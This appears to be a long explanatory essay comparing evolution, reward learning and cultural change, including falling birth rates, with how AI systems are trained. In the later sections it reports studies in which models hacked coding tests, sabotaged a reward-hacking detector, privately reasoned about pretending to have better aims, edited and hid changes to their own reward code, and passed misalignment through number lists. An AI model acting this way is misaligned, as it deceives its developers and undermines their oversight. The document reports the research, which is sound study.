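The most successful bird eats 409 worms over its life, more than 370 times as many as the bird rewarded only for eating worms, which finds one, expects more in the same place and gets stuck. The successful bird gets 0.147 for each worm, or about 60 units of reward in total. On every step it can also get up to 0.989 for doing something it hasn't recently done in that spot. Even if this novelty bonus averaged only half its maximum, it would bring in nearly 5,000 units, so someone who inspected the bird's rewards would think that it lived to explore.

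Another experiment produced something like play. The agent had to open boxes to get food, but for the first half of its life all the boxes were empty. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when the food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had no reason to practise and did not begin to learn that opening boxes leads to food until the food appeared.

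These results show that a small genome and a changed environment aren't the only possible reasons for wanting something other than fitness. The researchers included fitness itself among the candidate rewards, and other rewards did better even though they were chosen and tested in the same environments. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the learner's limits. They say a simple fitness-based reward would be good enough if an agent could learn for long enough in a stable environment, with a method sure to find the best behaviour. They searched for rewards directly rather than simulating births and deaths. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* describes a 2024 simulation that does include them, in which agents inherit slightly altered copies of a parent's reward function, learn from it, and die of hunger or old age.

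### Why selection would make people like food

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They ask why selection led people to value food and sex for their own sake, rather than giving them the single aim of having descendants and leaving them to work out that eating helps.

In their model, an agent gets one chance to accept or reject something, such as an opportunity to eat. It succeeds if it survives to reproduce, which has probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent can only estimate *p* and *q*, and *δ* is its estimate of *p* − *q*. It values success at 1 and eating itself at *y*, so it accepts when *y* + *δ* is greater than zero. If *y* is zero, it eats only when it thinks eating will help it reproduce. If *y* is positive, it also likes eating for its own sake.

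They prove that the value of *y* with the greatest fitness satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

When the agent can't decide between eating and not eating, the two options should on average be equally good for its fitness. If the agent reads its evidence correctly, this happens at *y* = 0, and selection favours caring only about descendants. If it misjudges close cases, liking or disliking the act itself can correct the errors.

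In one of their examples, an agent knows exactly how dangerous it is to eat but has no idea how dangerous it is to go hungry. Its chance of success if it eats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it knows this chance. Its chance if it doesn't eat is always one third, but its estimate of this is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time. The optimal liking for food, *y* = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An agent that knew both chances would succeed 55.6% of the time and would gain nothing from liking food.

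So a liking for food only partly makes up for a lack of understanding. The strength of a liking depends on the mistake the agent would otherwise make, so it need not match how much the thing contributes to fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels say that courtship, for instance, need not be pleasant for someone who likes sex and knows what leads to it. People can decide when to court, but the urge to blink overrides almost any decision not to, presumably because nobody has ever had reliable evidence that it was a good time to stop blinking.

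They apply the same idea to temptation. A hunter who thinks a hunt is too dangerous may well be right, because he can observe the dangers. He is less likely to be right that he can safely leave a steak uneaten because food is plentiful, since famine may follow many good years. It therefore helps if a steak in front of him is harder to resist than one he would have to hunt. On this account, people who put the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner are dealing with a useful adaptation rather than a mismatch between ancient tastes and modern snacks.

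Another explanation is that the information evolution provides differs from what an individual can learn. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, observes that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, while only the individual knows where the food is today. A built-in liking for food makes use of both kinds of information. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite the economist Arthur Robson, who points out that births are too rare to learn from. A woman trying to learn which foods lead to more children would be past childbearing before she had enough data, but within a few days she can learn which foods are filling.

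All of this helps explain the motivational gap. It also suggests that AI may differ from humans, because there is less reason to substitute proxies for the real goal when the learner already understands that goal, as a language model may when developers begin to train its conduct. Developers may still use proxies because the real goal is hard to measure.

### Drugs and the signal that teaches

Addictive drugs are a clear example of something humans find rewarding that doesn't increase their fitness. Opioids, cocaine and nicotine increase the effect of dopamine, a chemical messenger that brain cells use in learning from reward. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice came. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead,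 and briefly stopped firing if no juice followed. Their activity seemed to reflect the difference between the reward the monkey received and the reward it expected.

Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity:

error = reward + (*γ* × predicted value of the next situation) − predicted value of the present one

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner raises its prediction if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative. If a glass of juice is worth 1 and each glass corrects half the error, the predicted value goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and levels off at 1. After that, the juice teaches the drinker nothing more.

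The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that drugs prevent this levelling off. If a drug releases dopamine directly, the error can never fall below some positive amount, however well the user predicts the effect. With a minimum error of 0.2 and the same learning rate, every dose would add at least 0.1 to the drug's predicted value, which would eventually exceed the value of food, work and family. If Redish's model is right, a new signal that comes with cocaine should gain value even when another signal already fully predicts the cocaine. Panlilio and colleagues tested this on rats in 2007 and found that the new signal gained little value, as it would with food. The simple version of the model therefore seems to be wrong, but good evidence supports the general idea that drugs act on the system that teaches the brain what to value.

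A sweetener gives a false signal through taste, whereas cocaine acts in the brain, where no sense can check what the user has gained. Users can come to crave a drug that none of their ancestors encountered, and may put it before feeding themselves or their children. Dependence on opioids also makes an early death several times more likely. Pure cocaine and heroin are modern products, so the changed environment is also part of the cause, but the craving would not develop without learning from reward.

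Drugs also show that people don't simply pursue reward. Most people who have heard that heroin is intensely pleasurable never try it, because it would endanger other things they already want. Many people who are dependent on a drug want to quit, and some report craving it long after they stopped enjoying it.

### Which kind of learning corresponds to training

If people's goals come from learning within a lifetime, it is natural to compare AI training with a lifetime rather than with evolution, as Byrnes has argued at length. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, one of his earlier essays, defines what the comparison with evolution requires for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. An automated outer search must find an inner algorithm and do most of the design work, and the inner algorithm must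 then be intelligent without further help from the search.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will build AGI in this way. People designed the standard learning algorithms themselves, as they did aircraft, rather than finding them by automated search. Automated search is good at producing complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms usually rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run. So he expects people to write the learning algorithm and the reward function, as they do when they train a program to play Pac-Man. He concedes that GPT-3, the language model of the time, had learned to learn in a limited way, but doubts that this kind of learning would be enough.

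This comparison is less reassuring than it may sound. In the story of Ev, a designer gives humans sensible drives and returns 100,000 years later. She wanted people to explore the land around them, but finds them indoors exploring video game worlds. She also finds people who care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some are altering her design, taking Ozempic because they dislike their appetite or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. Byrnes concludes that the developers of an AGI should expect similar surprises even if they write its drives carefully, especially if it can invent new technology.

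Developers might avoid some surprises by copying a reward function that is known to work. The blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky why researchers couldn't study how evolution gave humans a moral sense and then build AIs on the same design. Yudkowsky replied that gradient descent on an enormous network would never produce something like an evolved human, with a few megabytes of brain wiring and a childhood. Several readers objected that developers would write those megabytes themselves, as part of the training code, and that gradient descent would take the place of the childhood. Their answer is sound in principle, but nobody yet knows what those megabytes contain.

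Pope also compares training with a lifetime, but is more optimistic. Unlike developers, selection could not intervene while a person was learning, and Pope blames this peculiarity of evolution for the mismatch between human values and fitness. To repeat evolution's failure, he says, developers would have to build a learner inside the learner, give the inner one rewards unrelated to human values, let it do far more learning than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised.

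Defenders of the comparison with evolution think the difference in supervision is one of degree. A person takes about 50 years to have children and grandchildren, whereas a long training run takes about five months, so feedback on a model is roughly 120 times faster. An AI also reads and thinks much more in five months than a person could, so the gap may be smaller when measured by the amount of reading and thinking between corrections. Critics reply that it is fairer to compare a training run with the thousands of years that selection typically needs to change a trait.

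Developers do share one of evolution's problems. A learner that is rewarded only at the very end may never get there, so developers often reward progress too. In a well-known case from 1998, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. The following year, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a remedy, which is to give each situation a score, such as closeness to the goal, and make the bonus equal to the change in that score. Riding in a circle then gains nothing, because the program loses as much by moving away as it gains by getting closer. More generally, bonuses of this form don't change which behaviour is best, so developers can use them to help a learner without changing its target. Singh and colleagues note, however, that such bonuses are not enough for a learner that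 can't reach the best behaviour anyway, such as their bird.

The step from fitness to human reward corresponds to the step from what developers intend to the reward function they write. The step from human reward to human values corresponds to training. Either step could fail, and an argument that goes straight from fitness to values doesn't distinguish the two failures. Developers could address the first with a better reward function, but the second might occur even with a perfect one.

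People disagree about how much each step contributed to the human case. In an answer under *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes attributes part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares to this question. He thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, while others, such as Tooby and Cosmides, give learning a smaller role and evolved mechanisms a larger one. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to the second view. If adult motives are mostly innate, then selection shaped the motives themselves, and the comparison between selection and gradient descent looks better.

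### Long chains of reasoning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train recent language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, sometimes tens of thousands of words long. The weights don't change while the model reasons, but it can try out ideas, identify mistakes and set intermediate goals. In the same discussion, the researcher Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution may be the better comparison for systems that learn how to learn. Some readers of Pope's essay have asked whether long reasoning already meets his conditions for repeating evolution's failure, since the training score often depends only on the final answer.

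There are two good reasons to think that a model's chain of reasoning isn't quite like a human lifetime. First, gradient descent can act on the content of the reasoning, because it changes the probability of every word in the chain, and developers can also score the reasoning directly. Natural selection can't write anything a person thought or saw into their children's genes. Second, the model starts each chain with everything it learned in training, whereas a baby is born without what its parents learned.

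Both reasons could weaken. Developers may let models reason in internal numbers rather than words if that turns out to be more efficient, which would make the content of the reasoning much harder to judge. A system that worked on one project for months and kept its own notes would also have far more opportunity to form aims between corrections. At present, though, a chain of reasoning seems more like a train of thought than a lifetime, and there is little evidence that models acquire lasting new goals while reasoning.

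### Whether reward becomes the goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against assuming that an AI trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In his view, reward changes the learner, and there is no general reason for the learner to care about reward.

Suppose, for example, that a network has to press one of two buttons and has a single weight *w*. It presses the left one with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), so *p* is 0.5 when *w* is zero. After each left press, one common training method adds the reward times (1 − *p*) to *w*. If the reward is 1, *w* goes from 0 to 0.5 and *p* rises to 0.62. If the reward is 0, nothing changes. The reward determines the size of the adjustment, but the network never receives it as an input. After enough rewarded presses, the network presses the left button almost every time, and it would continue to do so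 if training ended and the rewards stopped.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a switch whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that it could press the switch itself, but it has no obvious motive to, because training has only strengthened its thoughts about rubbish. People also avoid heroin for much the same reason. Byrnes agrees that a model trained on a reward function need not have the goal of maximizing it or even know what it is, and he thinks this can be shown without bringing in evolution.

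Whether a learner aims at reward depends on how it works. The bird in the worm experiment aims at reward, because at every step its program calculates which plan will bring the most. The agent with food and water is an intermediate case, because it acts on stored predictions of reward. Language models are closer to the network with the two buttons, but their training text also includes discussion of rewards and graders. If a model happens to reason about what the grader is looking for, and this leads to higher scores, training will strengthen that way of reasoning. Turner's argument shows that a learner doesn't have to end up wanting reward, but it doesn't rule out that some learners will.

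If reward is not the learner's goal, that counts against optimists as well as pessimists, because even a perfect reward function doesn't guarantee that the learner acquires the right goal. The goal it acquires depends on which thoughts and habits were active when the rewards came.

### Coding tests that a model can cheat

The most relevant experiment so far comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests can write one that exits immediately and reports success before the tests have run.

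The researchers took a model that had not yet been trained to behave well and gave it documents describing several such tricks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about pretending to have better aims than it did.

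The first loss occurred because the developers wanted working programs but rewarded passed tests. The second is evident in the model's sabotage of the detector, which earned it no reward, so it had not simply come to want reward. It seems to have learned something more general about what sort of system it was. This resembles the earlier finding that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a harmful persona already present in a model, except that here the model discovered much of the bad behaviour itself during training.

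Three changes in training reduced the wider misbehaviour. One was to stop the cheating, for instance by penalizing it. Another was to make the later safety training more varied. Ordinary safety training, which consists of conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained on longer tasks with tools. Adding such tasks to the safety training worked better.

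The third change was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model may learn to break rules more generally when it cheats against instructions but not when it cheats with permission, much as people can bluff at poker without becoming liars, since everyone agreed to the game.

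This is strong evidence for Turner's view, because the models ended up with different dispositions even though the reward and almost all of the rewarded behaviour were the same with and without the extra instruction. This result is also evidence against any simple comparison with evolution, since natural selection could not provide people with an explanation of what a reward was for.

The researchers supplied the documents about cheating and picked tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has such effects. They say the resulting models were not dangerous, because their misbehaviour was easy to detect.

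An earlier Anthropic study suggests that models can also learn to go after the reward itself. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that progressed from flattery to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, without having trained it to tamper with that code. It changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts. The behaviour was very rare even after training that encouraged it, but developers still can't assume that a model will be indifferent to its reward.

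## Cultural evolution and the fall in birth rates

People learn much of what they want from one another. A child picks up a language, a religion and some idea of how many children a family should have, and may later pass on a version of these. Cultural evolution can be much faster than genetic change, because people can take up new habits within a lifetime. The fall in birth rates over the past two centuries is the best-known case in which cultural evolution may have left people with fewer descendants.

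### From five children to two

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the birth rates of a single year applied throughout her childbearing life. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the world average fell from 4.8 in 1970 to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024. The decline began in Europe and Northern America in the nineteenth century. It began in many Latin American and East Asian countries in the second half of the twentieth century and was faster there. It has now started everywhere, although Africa still averages 4.0 births per woman, according to Pew Research Center.

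A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. More than two thirds of the world's people live in countries below that level, and China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine are below 1.0. The EU's rate fell from 2.62 in 1964 to 1.34 in 2024 (Euronews, 2026) and has been below 2.1 since the mid-1970s. If it stayed at 1.34, a generation of 100 people would have about 64 children and 41 grandchildren.

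The United Nations expects the world average fertility rate to reach 2.1 births per woman in 2050. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* describes a 2026 analysis by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who think humanity is probably below replacement already. They put the replacement level for the whole world nearer 2.20, because more children die in poor countries. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a current rate of 2.25, which is close enough to 2.20 that a small error in either number could mean fertility is already below replacement.

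Part of the fall in birth rates did not reduce the number of children who survived to adulthood. If one child in three dies, a couple who want three grown children need 4.5 births on average, but if nearly every child lives, they need only three. Better survival can't explain why couples in rich countries now raise fewer than two children when they could afford to feed several more. Modern contraceptives made it easier to have a small family, but they can't have started the decline in Europe, which was well under way before the pill.

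### Vining's problem

In a range of pre-industrial societies, richer and higher-ranking men had more children, as we would expect if people turned spare resources into descendants. In modern societies this link has weakened and sometimes reversed. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of natural selection. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) summarizes the evidence from both kinds of society.

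The reversal is not universal. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who scored higher on cognitive tests at conscription went on to have more children. In the older Swedish generation that Goodman and colleagues studied, men from higher-status homes also had more children, largely because fewer remained childless. But a prosperous Swede with two or three children could have supported several more, so part of the puzzle remains even where the rich have slightly larger families than the poor.

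### Whether small families pay off later

One explanation is that parents now invest more in each child. When employers pay for skill, parents can usefully spend almost any amount on education, and each additional child leaves less for the others. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people respond by having fewer children because they evolved to seek status, which on his account is a proxy for fitness, much as sweetness is a proxy for energy. In the past, people with wealth and status were more likely to have children who survived and reproduced, so selection favoured people who sought wealth and status and didn't put either at risk by having a large family. Now almost every child survives and few people are too poor to reproduce, but parents still have fewer children for the sake of status.

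Other researchers have suggested that small families increase fitness in later generations. A couple whose two children have three children each has six grandchildren, while a couple whose four children have one each has four. If wealth passes down a family, the gain might take several generations to appear, or might appear only in a crisis that poorer families don't survive. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out that many early studies of this idea were theoretical.

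Goodman and colleagues tested this idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. Those who grew up in small families got better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more. After adjustment for their parents' social position and other circumstances, people from families of one or two children had marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. The advantage persisted in later generations but shrank. Family size in the original household explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort members, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

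There was no corresponding gain in descendants. The researchers estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness by calculating how many more children each living descendant could expect, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They weighted these expected births by relatedness, counting a half for the cohort member's children, a quarter for grandchildren and so on. The total rose almost linearly with the number of children the cohort member had and didn't level off even for the largest families, so the number that would have maximized fitness was far above the actual average of 1.7.

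This is strong but limited evidence against a delayed benefit. People who had many children may have been healthier or had more help, which could hide some of the disadvantage of large families. Sweden also had no famine or invasion during those years, so the study couldn't detect an advantage that appears only in a catastrophe. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that researchers who modelled such crises found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which late-breeding families with few children outcompete others.

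Larger families did have a reproductive drawback in some earlier populations. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found that each extra birth added fewer descendants than the last for landless women, but not for women in landowning families. In modern Sweden, where almost all children survive, this drawback seems to have disappeared, though larger families still reduce a child's education and income.

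The educational benefit of having few siblings was greatest in high-status Swedish homes. Goodman and colleagues suggest this may be because the state pays for ordinary schooling, so family size matters most where parents would buy extra tuition. If so, wealthy parents have more to gain from stopping at two children, which would help explain Vining's problem without appealing to copying.

### Copying the successful, and losing touch with relatives

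Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the mathematical study of cultural evolution, proposed another explanation in the 1980s. People often can't tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so they copy many of them. This is usually an easy way to learn, but it can also spread habits that don't help the people who copy them. In a modern economy, someone who wants to become a professor or a chief executive may have to spend their twenties and thirties studying and working, and so have fewer children. Such people are also more visible than parents of large families. Even if she never mentions family size, a teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, some of whom will follow her into a career that leaves little time for children.

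Lesley Newson and colleagues propose that birth rates fell because people began to talk less with relatives and more with non-relatives. Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children, so they may be slightly more inclined than friends or colleagues to encourage births. In a village full of kin, this bias can be enough to maintain a norm of large families. When people move to cities, attend school and work among strangers, they hear less of this encouragement and the norm weakens. Newson's team found some support for the bias in role-playing studies, in which people judged reproductive decisions differently when they imagined themselves as relatives.

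Relatives do not always encourage childbearing. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* (2026) reports that women whose maternal grandmother was still alive when they were 15 had more children over their lives, but that siblings may have competed for inheritance and spouses. Colleran also describes the effects of kin on births as highly varied. Even so, relatives could have supported a general norm of large families while some of them competed for inheritance.

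Copying successful people can explain the spread of small families better than it can explain their origin. Most of the models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, which is part of what needs explaining. Boyd and Richerson propose that competition for a few prestigious positions creates this difference, an explanation very close to the economic account. The first families to limit births may have done so because they were competing for status, and many others may then have imitated them.

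### How a norm can spread while its carriers have fewer children

Suppose there are 100 couples. Ten follow a small-family norm and raise two children each, and the other 90 raise three each. Everyone survives and marries someone with the same norm. If every child adopted their parents' norm, 20 of the 290 children would follow the small-family norm, so its share would fall from 10% to 6.9%.

Now suppose the ten small-family couples are the schoolteachers, and one in five of the children from larger families comes to want a life like theirs. Those 54 children join the schoolteachers' own 20, so 74 of the 290 children, or 25.5%, favour small families. The table shows what happens if these rules continue to hold.

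| Generation | Small-family share if children copy only parents | Small-family share if teachers influence one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 41.0% |

With one child in five switching, the share levels off at 60%. If more than one in three switched, the small-family norm would eventually take over completely, because a large-family couple would then have fewer than two children who kept the large-family norm. More generally, let *n* be the number of children in a small family, *N* the number in a large one, and *c* the chance that a child from a large family switches. The norm takes over when

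*N*(1 − *c*) < *n*

Throughout, couples who follow the norm have a third fewer children than other couples. The norm spreads because it gains more followers through the schools than it loses through low birth rates.

The left-hand column shows why it matters whom people learn from. When children learn only from their parents, a norm can spread only if its followers have more surviving children than others. Norms that people also learn from teachers, friends, newspapers and television can spread without meeting this condition. One model in Colleran's review, by Kendal and colleagues, adds a tendency to conform to the majority, which slows the spread of a new norm. In that model, a preference for few children can still spread against strong natural selection if people learn a good deal from their peers and the pressure to conform is weak.

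### Separating culture from income and child survival

Income, schooling, child survival and ideas about family size tend to change together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Schooling is the hardest to separate from the others, because it makes children more expensive, delays marriage, raises women's earnings and exposes pupils to new ideas. A finding that educated women have fewer children is therefore compatible with every explanation above. Colleran thinks it is a mistake to treat economics and culture as rival explanations, partly because schools and labour markets are products of culture. The United Nations also attributes the decline to both, with costs per child rising as new attitudes spread.

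Some evidence points to culture. After fertility falls in one group, it often falls in neighbouring groups at successively lower levels of economic development, especially when they share a language or religion with groups where it has already fallen. If income and child survival were the only causes, a shared language should make little difference. The Amish and similar groups in the United States have large families even though the country is rich and has low child mortality. But they leave school early and avoid many of the careers that compete with parenthood, so they also face different trade-offs in having children.

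The clearest case may be Brazilian television. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compares parts of the country that the Globo network reached in different years. Globo's popular soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none. After the signal arrived, women's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5% compared with places that did not yet have it. A television signal doesn't make children more expensive or more likely to survive, so the most likely cause is what people saw. The effect is small next to a national decline of several births per woman, and television brought advertisements as well as soap operas, but the study shows that copying can lower birth rates.

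A preference for small families explains only part of the shortfall. The United Nations notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they would like. Someone who would like three children but stops at one because of rent is limited more by circumstances than by a new norm about family size.

Culture explains some of the gap between how people behave and what would maximize their fitness, but very little of the gap in motivation, which existed before schools and television. Culture has changed what people have to do to win respect, but they wanted respect long before universities existed.

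### Whether culture widened the gap

Writers on AI have been more interested in how culture increased human abilities. Pope argues in his 2023 essay that culture explains why humans surpassed other animals so quickly. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate across generations.

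Pope illustrates the difference in speed with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, that leaves more than 100,000 adjustments for each step of selection. Pope concludes that AI development has no comparable speedup available, because developers already put most of their computing power into training the model itself and very little into an outer search that discards what each model learned. He expects a smaller, loosely similar jump if AI systems begin to do AI research or gather their own training data.

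The calculation assumes that an adjustment in a brain and a generation of selection are worth about the same, which nobody knows how to check. It also depends heavily on the guess about how much gets passed on. If that were one part in a million, culture would be about 1,000 times as fast as selection. Culture is surely faster, but we can't tell from the calculation by how much.

In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this history. He points out that other animals also pass on what they have learned, by teaching and by letting their young imitate them. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which could support much imitation. He thinks that if passing on more knowledge had been so valuable, evolution could easily have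 expanded teaching and imitation long before humans appeared.

Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been a discovery rather than an increase in how much information people could pass on. In his toy example, ancestral humans could raise their fitness by half by reciting a spell 128 bits long. Any ape that can imitate could pass on 128 bits, but somebody has to find the right ones first. Grammar or the control of fire might have been such a discovery. Once each learner passed a practice on to more than one other person, on average, such practices would have spread and competed as genes do, starting a second evolutionary process.

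One reader replied that imitation without language can't transmit general knowledge of the world, so animal teaching is irrelevant. Kulveit answered that language is exactly the kind of sudden discovery he had in mind. Another reader argued that even the first modern humans had only a moderate advantage over their relatives, and that farming was the real turning point. The disagreement supports Kulveit's main conclusion that people understand the human transition too poorly to rule out a similar jump in AI or to predict one from it.

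Neither account implies that faster cultural change must take people further from maximizing fitness. Fire, farming and vaccination all spread by copying, and they greatly increased the number of surviving descendants. Kulveit thinks it unsurprising that a search as fast as culture found such benefits. After thousands of years in which it mostly helped people multiply, culture took them further from maximizing fitness in the last two centuries, when they began to learn a great deal from people other than their parents and when raising children competed with other ways of gaining status.

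### Stories about AI in the training text

A language model learns human norms and stories from its training text before it receives any reward for its behavior. A child also learns from other people, but weighs what they teach against hunger, pain and affection. A language model starts training with random weights and has nothing like these to set against the text, so copying probably matters more for it than for a child. The comparison works best if, as Byrnes proposes, training corresponds to a human lifetime.

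Some of the text that language models are trained on is about AI itself, including decades of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material affects a model's behaviour by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on varying numbers of documents about AI. Adding invented documents about AI behaving badly made the model score worse on a test of misaligned choices. Adding documents about AI behaving well reduced its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

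This resembles the Brazilian result, since in both cases stories about a certain kind of character changed the behaviour of those who resembled the character. However, the models were small by current standards, and changing a model's answers about imagined situations is easier than changing what it does during long tasks. The study also shows how developers can use the effect, by writing the helpful documents themselves.

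### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on another's output because this transfers skills efficiently. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that other traits can also transfer unnoticed. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

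Misalignment, a more worrying trait, was passed on in the same way. When a model that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code generated the numbers, the copy also began to give misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

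A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and that the teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1. Training raises the teacher's second weight, which controls how it rates owls, to 2. On a question that has nothing to do with owls, with inputs of 2 and 1, the teacher's output is 4 and the student's is 3. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's answer, at 0.05 times the slope of the squared error, changes the student's weights to 1.2 and 1.1, so the weight that controls how it rates owls has moved towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs on any data never moves the student away from the teacher overall, provided that both started from the same weights. In a student that started from different weights, the corresponding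 weight might control something else.

Human copying has no close equivalent to this, because two people don't start life with identical brains. The nearest example is a pupil who copies a teacher's way of life as well as the lesson, and so also acquires habits that nobody chose to teach.

Repeated copying can also lose information. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each model in a series trains on text generated by the previous one, unusual content disappears first and the output eventually degenerates. Developers can largely prevent this by keeping the original human text in the training data. Small human populations can lose skills in a similar way, when the few people who know how to do something die before anyone learns it from them.

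### Messages and notes

Kulveit remarks that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open another chat, the model cannot use that information there. Each conversation is in this way like the life of an animal in Pope's account, whose knowledge dies with it. Developers have since given many AI agents notes that they can reread later, or let them send one another messages, so that something learned in one session can affect another without any change to the weights. This parallel fits the view that compares a person's lifetime to what a model does while it runs.

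Such channels can spread harmful content much as the schools spread the small-family norm. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and stored images. They gave one agent an image designed to make it misbehave and pass the image on. The image spread to almost all the others. It did nothing useful for the agents or their developers, and spread only because agents that received it tended to send it on. Because the researchers designed the image to spread, the simulation doesn't show that harmful goals will arise and spread among agents on their own.

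### Who chooses what to copy

The comparison with human culture is weakest when it comes to control. Nobody decided that Europeans should want two children, or could have withdrawn the idea once it spread. A company can decide what its models read, remove documents, delete an agent's notes, and return to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. It can also refuse to train on the output of a model it doesn't trust, which is a better safeguard than inspecting the output, given what happened with the lists of numbers.

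This control is incomplete. Training sets are too large for people to read, and they contain more and more text that people posted online without disclosing that other models wrote it. Developers also have a reason to copy from whichever model performs best on tests of ability. Like copying a successful person without knowing which habits made them successful, this could spread a trait through many models even if the trait did not contribute to the good results.

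## Whether natural selection can keep up with the change

A species can adapt quickly to a changed environment if its generations are short. Peppered moths breed once a year, so selection had dozens of generations to darken them while soot was blackening English cities. Modern contraception, mass schooling and city life opened the behavioural gap in humans, but it has lasted partly because selection is slow in a species with only three or four generations in a century. If those conditions had spread over 100,000 years instead of about two centuries, the people most inclined to respond by having few children would have left few descendants to inherit the inclination, and the gap might never have grown large.

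Selection rarely catches up completely, even in the wild. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a textbook estimate that a species' average fitness should rise by a few percent per generation if nothing else changed, but changing surroundings and harmful mutations keep cancelling the gains. Selection can be quick when a single gene matters a lot. In an example from the same textbook, one variant multiplies by four each generation and the other by three, and the first goes from half of the population to almost 90% in seven generations, which would be about two centuries for humans.

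The number of children people have depends on more than one gene. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, treat it as a composite of other traits, such as the wish for children, conscientiousness and physiology. They use a formula from animal breeding to estimate how fast such a trait can change.

### The breeder's equation

The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait will change in one generation:

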